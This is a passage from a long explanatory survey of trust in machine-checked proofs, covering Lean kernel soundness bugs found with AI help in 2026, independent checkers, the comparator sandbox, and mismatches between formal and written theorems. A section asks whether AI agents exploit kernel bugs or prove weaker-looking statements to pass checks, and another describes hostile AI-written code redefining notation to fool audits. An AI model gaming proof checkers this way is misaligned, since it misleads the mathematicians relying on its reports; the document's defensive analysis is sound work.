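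One such shortcut is to verify a smaller network in place of the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) do this in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* by merging neurons that have similar output ranges and widening the later calculations to allow for the difference. One part of the proof shows that the smaller network meets the specification, and the other shows that its possible outputs include all those of the original. The team expects shorter proofs but has published only the design, without experiments.

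### From a network to a whole system

Users rarely need a proof about a network alone, because the network is usually one part of a larger system. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) extends proof-carrying code to programs that combine ordinary code with neural networks. Its example is a car whose network controls the brakes as it follows another car that is moving at constant speed. If the car behind is closing at 20 metres per second and brakes at its maximum of 5 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres before the two cars' speeds match.

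The proof that the cars never collide has three parts:

- The network orders at least this much braking whenever the gap is larger than the stopping distance.
- This remains true after other code has converted sensor readings into the network's inputs and its output into a braking command.
- By the laws of motion, a car that brakes this hard never hits the one in front.

A neural network verifier can prove only the first part. The rest requires calculus and ordinary program verification, usually in a different proof tool. Komendantskaya describes a language called Vehicle that passes the first part to Marabou and the last to the proof assistant Agda. Building a certified proof checker into such languages is still future work, so Marabou remains in the trusted computing base of the combined proof.

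The files that describe the network and the specification belong there too. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that verifiers analyse a translation of the network into a standard format, ONNX, which has no formal definition. Its documentation describes the convolution operator only as one that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". The first version of VNN-LIB, the usual format for specifications, had no formal grammar, but the version released in 2026 has one. Marabou's proofs also describe exact arithmetic, so they don't account for the difference between real numbers and floating point.

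### How far verification scales

For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The specification allowed every pixel to change by up to the amount shown, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pictures and network | Change per pixel | Correctly labelled | Proved robust | Timed out |
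|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The wide network seems less robust in the first two rows, but this may only reflect the time limit. If the wide network is robust on every picture that timed out, its robust accuracy is 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network, so it is unknown which of the two is more robust.

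The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Verifiers that produce proofs have handled much smaller networks. The digit classifier in Isac and colleagues' experiments had seven layers of 250 neurons and about 575,000 parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, about 300,000 times as many as the classifier. Leading developers generally no longer publish the size of their models. Faster computers alone will not close this gap, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

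Language models are hard to verify both because they are large and because nobody has a formal specification for most of what people want from them. One benchmark in the contest, safeNLP, avoids both problems by verifying a small filter instead. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the filter, a network with 128 hidden neurons, uses them to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The specification covers a box containing the numbers for one sentence and for a set of machine-generated rewordings. A proof guarantees that the filter gives the right answer for every point in the box. It does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it neither assumes nor proves anything about the language model that produced the numbers.

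## Bugs in the Lean proof checker in 2026 and the checkers built in response

Several of the verified checkers described so far depend on proof assistants. Lean checked the soundness proof for Keel, the replacement proof checker for Linux, and Isabelle/HOL checked the one for Pratt's prime certificates. AI-written mathematics depends on proof assistants even more. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and half a million lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Nobody will read 13 million lines, so trust in such a proof depends on trust in the program that checks it.

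### What a kernel does

People and AI models write Lean proofs with many shortcuts, such as an instruction to simplify both sides of an equation. A large program called the *elaborator* expands the shortcuts into a *proof term*, which contains every logical step. The kernel then checks the term and should reject it if it is invalid, so users don't have to trust the elaborator.

As in Necula and Lee's system, a proof's type is the statement it proves. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So a function that swaps a pair's components can prove "if A and B, then B and A". To check this proof, the kernel works out the type of each part. The input has type "A and B", so its first component has type A and its second has type B, and the swapped pair has type "B and A". The function's type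 therefore matches the theorem. If the function returned the pair unswapped, the types would differ and the kernel would reject the proof.

The kernel also has two harder jobs. The first is to decide by calculation whether two expressions are equal, so that a proof about 2 + 2 can serve as a proof about 4. The second is to approve new types. An *inductive type* is defined by a list of ways to build its members. For example, a whole number is either zero or the successor of another whole number. The kernel generates the rule for proofs by induction from this list, so a mistake here can give users a false rule of reasoning.

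### Stored proofs and protected theorems

In the late 1960s Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, an early language for writing machine-checkable mathematics. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after him, if it produces complete proofs that a small, separately written program can check. Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) store proof terms for this purpose. Each stored term is a certificate that anyone can recheck with an *independent checker*, one written separately from the official kernel.

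Robin Milner's LCF system, from the 1970s, works differently. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) explains that Milner designed the programming language ML so that theorems could be an *abstract type*, meaning that only one protected piece of code can create them. This code has a function for each rule of logic, such as one that takes the theorems "P" and "if P, then Q" and returns "Q". Other programs can call these functions in any order, but they have no other way to make a theorem. The system can therefore discard each step after carrying it out, which saves a great deal of memory.

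Isabelle and HOL Light follow Milner's design. They need not keep a certificate when they accept a theorem, so a sceptic has to rerun the original proof script on the same software. This is like a SAT solver answering "unsatisfiable" without a proof, except that users have to trust much less code.

### The Collatz "disproof"

Earlier in 2026, researchers using Anthropic's Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Paulson attributes a number of Rocq's earlier soundness bugs to the way the kernel handled pattern matching in recursive functions, which are functions that call themselves. A kernel has to check these functions strictly, because one that calls itself forever could be declared to return a proof of False without ever returning one.

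According to Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, news of bugs in Coq encouraged Lean's designers to choose a simpler kernel, and nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. For Lean 4, the developers added features to make the kernel faster, which introduced some soundness bugs. The redesign also broke the existing independent checkers.

On 22 July 2026 the developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had not checked certain definitions for stray variables. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the problem was minor because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Anyone who exported the proof and checked it in a separate process was safe.

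Exporting did not protect against the bug behind Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, published three days later. The bug was in how the kernel checked *nested* inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type and checks that instead. If the original type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted it, so the kernel never checked the expression in that position. Kumar's file had an invalid expression there.

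The file also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda did inspect the expression, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, such as the first half of a pair, this version didn't check which type of structure the expression named. The invalid expression was of this kind. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug, and the latest version no longer had it.

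Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find both bugs.

The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, stresses that the fault was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's elaborator would have caught the invalid expression, but an AI-written program can bypass the elaborator and send a definition straight to the kernel. Some users proposed blocking this route, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, and the kernel must reject bad input wherever it comes from.

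### The bug hunt in August

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The search had led to six more fixes by 1 August. The release notes of Lean (2026) for version 4.33 list three of the six as soundness problems, only one of which could also affect proofs exported to a separate process. Nanoda caught all the mistakes.

Later that month Selsam reported three more ways to prove False, again found with OpenAI's internal models. The notes for Lean version 4.34 describe them (Lean, 2026). The table shows how nanoda handled the six soundness problems Selsam reported.

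| Reported | Mistake in the official software | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 August | The kernel did not detect that some types could turn out to be propositions | Caught it |
| By 1 August | A new type could use a name that the kernel generates for its auxiliary types | Caught it |
| By 1 August | A fault in the module system, which divides large projects into separate files | Caught it |
| Later in August | The kernel combined the results of earlier comparisons | Caught it |
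| Later in August | The kernel skipped a check when it could not tell whether an expression was a proposition | Accepted the false proof |
| Later in August | A 32-bit counter used to manage memory could overflow | Not affected |

The kernel combined comparisons to save time. Its test for equality is sound but incomplete, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after the first two tests it would treat A and C as equal too. Although A and C are in fact equal, this made the kernel's answer depend on which comparisons it had already made. A carefully built file used this to obtain an induction rule that did not match its own type. The new version stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

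The mistake that nanoda shared involves *proof irrelevance*, Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Because of this rule, Lean must prevent users from extracting data from a proof. For example, one can prove that some whole number is below 10 by giving 3 or by giving 7. Since the two proofs are equal, extracting the number from each would prove that 3 = 7. The kernel has a check to prevent this, but when it could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as ordinary data and skipped the check. It should have rejected the expression.

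The overflowing counter was a bug in Lean's runtime system, which the kernel runs on, and an attacker needed a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory to exploit it. Checkers that don't use this runtime were not affected.

### Thirty-six checkers

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers. They run a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, which gives each checker a set of valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers primarily by how few invalid proofs they accept. Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers there in February 2026. By early December there were 36, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Of the 36, 27 accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, although some skipped a few.

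A test suite can include only mistakes that somebody has thought of. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes a search for a stronger guarantee. The work began on 30 July with a modified version of nanoda, written with Claude, that had to justify every step in a simple formal version of set theory. This would have shown little about the checker in general, but each proof it accepted would have had its own guarantee. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

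Breitner's next checker, *con-leche*, has a single proof that covers everything it accepts. The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each expression of that type as a member of the set. Whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, all of them hold under this interpretation. The proposition False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False.

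De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, and a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. But con-leche's code and proof are also among the Arena's test files, and most of the other checkers, including nanoda, accept them, so a mistake that invalidates the result would have to get past all of these programs.

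Con-leche is a Lean program, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make it accept a bad proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust. The translation, *con-ron*, comes with a proof that it follows con-leche's method. That proof uses Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the Rust compiler has the same faults as Lean's. The pair offers less protection against an error in the shared specification, because both checkers would implement the same error.

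*Lean4lean*, by Mario Carneiro, is an older project to verify a checker for Lean. Carneiro modelled it closely on the official C++ kernel, so a complete proof would also reveal a good deal about the kernel that most people use. Progress has been slow. While preparing the 2024 paper, Carneiro found a mistake in an earlier handwritten proof about Lean's type theory, and several theorems that the verification needs became conjectures again. By the published version, Carneiro (2026) had proved parts of the checker correct and found one soundness bug. In October de Moura expected the verification to be finished within a few months. Breitner mentions rumours in December that AI had completed the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

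Since October, Lean has come with four other proof checkers, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a single command rechecks a project with all four and the official kernel. This may not work for the largest projects. One recent proof has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to other checkers does not scale to such sizes.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Others rushed to check the proof with con-leche. Because con-leche had been verified, they did not have to worry that the proof exploited a bug in the checker like those found in the summer. They still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis.

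### Do independent checkers fail independently?

In a June presentation, Lean (2026) argues for using several kernels because when two of them disagree, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. If two checkers each accepted one in 1,000 invalid proofs and their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same invalid proof only once in a million.

In general, however,

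P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first does)

The second factor is 1/1,000 only if a mistake by the first checker doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely. If the second checker shares a tenth of the first one's bugs, the factor is at least about 1/10. Both checkers then accept at least about one invalid proof in 10,000, a hundred times as many as the one in 1,000,000 expected if their mistakes were independent.

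Carneiro copied lean4lean's method for inductive types from the official kernel, which lacked a necessary check, so lean4lean lacked it too. Rechecking a proof with lean4lean therefore gave no protection against the bug in Kumar's file. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is not really an independent implementation. Still, its developers believe it did not have the proof-irrelevance bug that nanoda had.

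Separate authorship does not guarantee independent failures either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided whether radar readings justified launching an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given how often each version failed, independent failures would have coincided only about 130 times.

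Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, several versions compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the specification required. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers who have never met can make mistakes in the same places.

The Arena's results show the same clustering. Nine checkers accepted invalid proofs a total of 29 times, an average of 0.3 per test across 97 tests, but six of them did so on the same test, which combines nested inductive types with proof irrelevance. The six include two pairs of closely related versions, which explains only part of the overlap.

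The multiplication also assumes that invalid proofs turn up by chance. An attacker can look for a proof that gets past both checkers, and Kumar's file shows that even two unrelated bugs can be combined. Such an attack requires both checkers to have an exploitable bug at the same time. If each had one on a random tenth of days, both would have one on about 1% of days. Users of an outdated version are at greater risk because the attacker can read about its bugs in the public reports.

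Nanoda's record in 2026 suggests that a second checker is very useful but much less reliable than the multiplication implies. Nanoda caught most of the bugs that Selsam reported but missed one, and it missed another in Kumar's file because of a bug of its own.

### Do stored proofs make kernels larger?

Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks independent checking is not worth the resources it takes. In a post written five days after Kumar's "disproof" appeared, he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing proofs takes a lot of memory, and he compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't start either.

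Paulson also argues that the systems that store proofs have the larger kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones. Isabelle's kernel has no such rules, so software outside it constructs the same types from a few basic principles of logic, using ordinary definitions and theorems. That software was laborious to develop, but a mistake in it can only make a construction fail, not produce a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, and admits that Isabelle has had more bugs than either.

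The first part of the objection was out of date two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes from Selsam's first search. At least one of them could have affected exported proofs. However, these mistakes came from a deliberate search, and nobody has yet described an independent checker catching a false theorem that somebody was relying on.

The argument about kernel size is stronger, since the bug in Kumar's file was in the kind of code that Isabelle keeps out of its kernel. But storing proofs is probably not what makes Lean's kernel large, since a system with a very small logic could store them too. Lean has built-in inductive types mainly because its kernel can then use their equations automatically, by calculation. If users constructed these types from simpler ones, many of the equations would be theorems that each proof had to cite.

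Breitner has shown that the construction is also possible in Lean. The tool *lean-inductive-models*, a by-product of the abandoned checker, rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the expected equations hold. It also caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built from the kernel's combined comparisons. So Lean can have some of the benefits of Paulson's approach and still store its proofs.

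De Moura's main argument for proof terms is that they separate the program that finds a proof from the one that checks it. In Milner's design, both programs normally run in the same process, and the programming language has to protect the theorems from everything else in memory. With a stored proof, the checker can run in its own process or on another machine, and a user who distrusts one checker can choose another. This separation matters more when the proof comes from an AI model or a stranger than when mathematicians check their own work. Con-leche, for example, can recheck all of mathlib, much of which is older than con-leche.

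### Have AI agents exploited kernel bugs on their own?

Developers train AI models to produce proofs that Lean accepts. A model might therefore learn to use a kernel bug when the theorem is too hard to prove, or false. Breitner has not seen this happen. Apart from publicity stunts that only made an agent look devious, every attempt to exploit Lean that Breitner knows of came from an agent that somebody had asked to look for bugs. OpenAI's agents found their exploits during bug searches that Selsam was running.

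This is reassuring, but it is one expert's experience, and few people have looked systematically. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. The post recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and says nobody had applied them systematically to these papers. An exploit could have gone unnoticed in the papers, although rechecking the proofs with con-leche would expose any exploit that depends on a programming mistake in the official kernel.

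The new checkers have also made it harder to cheat by exploiting kernel bugs. It would be far easier for a model to prove a formal statement that looks like the intended theorem but is weaker, and every sound checker would accept the proof.

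## Whether a machine-checked theorem says what is claimed for it

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, provided the kernel and its logic are sound. But most people want to know whether the theorem announced in a paper is true, and often whether its written proof is right. Lean cannot compare a formal statement with an English sentence, or a formal proof with a written one, so someone has to read both and compare them.

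### Statements that look right

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. On the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks correct at first glance:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n differs from c^n. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but never accepts a proof of it, so people would soon notice the mistake.

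A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 101 and 103 do. One could write this as "for every N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4". The square is meant to make the order of p and q irrelevant. But in Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 101 − 1009 is 0, and any two different primes satisfy the inequality if p is the smaller. The formal statement then follows from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. A model could prove it in a few lines without showing anything about twin primes.

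Lean's library also supplies default values where ordinary mathematics has none. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining m as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every n equals n + 0. But Lean's library defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so the definition compiles with m = 0, and Lean accepts theorems about m even though the original text does not define a number.

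Errors in statements can be common when AI does the translating. In May 2026 a group at Meta announced that AI had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who inspected parts of it and rejected the claim. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and could not find one without a fatal error. Other AI models had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful to the books. McCarthy's verdict covers one book, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole project.

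A wrong definition in a shared library can also spoil every later theorem that uses it. This is one reason to be cautious about projects such as Jared Lichtman's, which aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

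### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

By Buzzard's count in the Xena post, 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's collection of 722 papers come with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code stated it. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were still incomplete.

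One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this corollary an impressive achievement but not the headline result. The mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for another of the papers, on the homotopy hypothesis, also falls short of its headline result. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures in the tests that nobody had run yet.

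A human expert can often easily tell whether a formal statement says what is claimed for it. Anyone who knows Lean can read a correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, even though Anthropic's proof of it has 13 million lines. Other statements are harder to check because they need definitions that mathlib does not yet contain. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib.

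The classification of finite simple groups is another such theorem. Groups describe symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 of those lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

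### Is the proof evidence for the definitions?

Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the classification's statement is right. A proof can support its own statement in this way because some errors in the definitions would make the statement false. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group. The real Monster would still be simple, but it would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and no sound kernel would accept a proof of it.

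The argument works only for mistakes that make the statement false. If a loose definition let extra groups onto the list, the list would still include every simple group, so the theorem would remain true. If the definition matched every group, the theorem would be trivial. A separate proof that every group on the list is simple would rule out both problems. In the earlier examples, a proof would be excellent evidence against the slip about zero in Fermat's Last Theorem but no evidence against the slip about subtraction in the twin prime conjecture.

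The strength of the evidence also depends on how hard the correct statement is to prove. Suppose that of 100 formal statements, 90 are correct, 8 are false by mistake and 2 are trivial by mistake. If an AI system can prove all 92 true statements, only the 2 trivial ones, about 2% of those proved, are wrong. If the correct statements are open problems and the system can prove only a tenth of them, it proves 9 correct statements and the same 2 trivial ones. About 18% of the proved statements are then wrong, compared with 10% of the original 100. Buzzard's argument is therefore strongest for theorems like the classification, which mathematicians had already proved on paper. For a surprising solution to an open problem, someone still needs to read the definitions.

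### Compiling the code and auditing its axioms

Compiling a proof can take more memory than a reviewer's computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean code that compiles may still not prove the theorem. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on the rest of a project. Authors can also declare their own *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. A lemma might look proved only because someone declared the hard part as an axiom.

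An axiom audit exposes both. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three that are standard and harmless:

- `propext`, which makes two propositions equal if each implies the other
- `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice
- `Quot.sound`, which allows Lean to treat related objects as equal

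Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. If part of the proof is missing, the list includes `sorryAx`. Another entry shows that the proof relied on running compiled code, so users must also trust Lean's compiler. Any other entry, apart from Lean's standard axioms, is an axiom that somebody added, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

Since the audit runs inside Lean, hostile code can get around it. Lean lets libraries define new notation and run programs during compilation. For example, a library could redefine a symbol so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem on the screen while the kernel checks something trivial. The reference manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called *comparator* when the stakes are high.

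### How comparator works

A person first writes the theorem's statement in a file called the challenge, in an environment they trust. The proof is in other files, which may come from an AI model or a stranger. Comparator compiles these files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the finished proof as plain data.

The remaining steps take place outside the sandbox, where the untrusted code can't interfere. Comparator checks that the exported data is well formed, then passes the proof to a kernel. Comparator then checks that the theorem just proved is the one in the challenge. If the proof's author has changed the meaning of a symbol, the two statements no longer match, and comparator rejects the proof.

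The table compares comparator with the axiom audit and with the double check mark that Lean's editor shows beside a theorem after the kernel accepts it.

| Problem | Check mark | Axiom audit | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof itself contains `sorry` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A lemma it uses contains `sorry` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The proof uses an added axiom | Missed | Caught | Caught |
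| A program inserts a theorem the kernel never checked | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A library changes what the statement means | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The person who wrote the statement made a mistake | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Comparator reduces what people have to read to the challenge and the definitions it uses. That is a few lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, but still thousands for the classification of finite simple groups, because a mistake in the definition of a sporadic group would be in the challenge too. OpenAI's code for the Lech paper includes a comparator challenge, but the challenge states only the corollary, so a proof can pass comparator without proving the paper's main theorem.

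Mathematicians who use AI sometimes explicitly separate the work of proving a theorem from the work of checking that its formal statement is faithful. In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), an AI system wrote the Lean proofs under a mathematician's direction. The project counted as finished when the code compiled, contained no `sorry` and used only Lean's own axioms. The mathematician remained responsible for whether the statement was faithful.

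Buzzard's last question, about kernel bugs, now has a good practical answer, since users can recheck a proof with several other checkers. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) also offers reassurance about the logic that these checkers share. It proves that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean's logic exactly when it is provable in standard set theory plus the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist.

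A small test suggests that Buzzard's first question is now the most likely to cause trouble. *The Footprint Moved*, from the site Artificial Wasteland, applies his questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's AI-written pages. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site had overstated what the files proved. AI agents compared the statements with the files, so the exact number may be unreliable.

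### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. The company published a written proof and a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". This is fair if "its" refers to the theorem as stated in Lean.

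The formal theorem is narrower than some readers of the announcement may have assumed. Hales describes it as blowup "with forcing", which means that an outside force acts on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* also says that the published version narrowed the claim. Lean did not check that a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

In October, Bastounis and colleagues raised the separate issue of whether the Lean proof supports the written one. To translate a proof, they write, an AI system typically starts with a correct Lean statement and a written argument, then revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't test whether the Lean proof follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

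They demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted that proof, but the original written proof is still wrong.

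The written and formal proofs in OpenAI's work differ in at least two places. One is in Lemma 8.6, where the written proof takes a smooth function F on a torus and looks for the function whose derivative in a certain direction is F. It uses m + 4 derivatives of F to bound the first m derivatives of that function, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5.

The discrepancy comes from an infinite sum. The written proof breaks F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, with larger values of |k| for shorter waves. Four extra derivatives make the waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−4. Recovering the unknown function from F can multiply each wave by up to a constant times (1 + |k|), which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3. This is the slowest whole-number rate of decay that gives a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the power −4 instead of −3 in this sum, which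 requires a fifth extra derivative.

Lean's version is weaker because it assumes more about F. This doesn't affect the main theorem, since F has derivatives of every order. The written version also appears to be right, because the calculation above is nearly the whole proof, but Lean has not checked that version.

The other difference is in an estimate that involves the fluid's pressure and helps to show that two solutions of the equations are the same. The Lean proof reaches a different bound, and neither bound clearly implies the other. The written proof cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier fact about them and compensates with an extra derivative. A formal proof can't cite a theorem that nobody has formalised, so the published theorem would have had to be proved first, which may be why the model used the easier fact.

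Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error* (Reed, 2026) quotes Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong." "Error" in that headline is misleading, since both versions of the lemma may be true. Circelli complained that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review".

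OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. Its repository describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" its papers. That is accurate for the main theorem, but it does not guarantee that Lean has checked every lemma as stated in the papers.

### Can anyone guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a book defines a number as the smallest n for which a given equation involving n has no solution in natural numbers. A faithful translator should refuse if no such n exists. By a result related to Hilbert's tenth problem, no algorithm can decide for every equation whether such an n exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

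This argument has the same limits as Rice's theorem. It rules out a translator that is always right, but not a correct translation of a particular paper. Human translators face the same obstacle. A careful translator could write the existence of n into the theorem as an explicit assumption, so that readers can see what remains to be proved. The textbook project and the Navier–Stokes comparison are better evidence of how current systems behave.

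The mismatch with the written proof doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes theorem is true. It matters to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, perhaps on a function with only m + 4 derivatives, because the Lean theorem doesn't apply to such a function. It also matters to anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. As Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains, that proof follows a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, so readers can study the same broad argument in an account that mathematicians have used for three decades.

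## Verified programs and the software and hardware beneath them

Unlike a theorem, a program that has been proved correct still has to run, and running it correctly depends on a compiler, a runtime system, an operating system and a processor. The proof usually covers none of these.

### A compression program that AI agents wrote and proved

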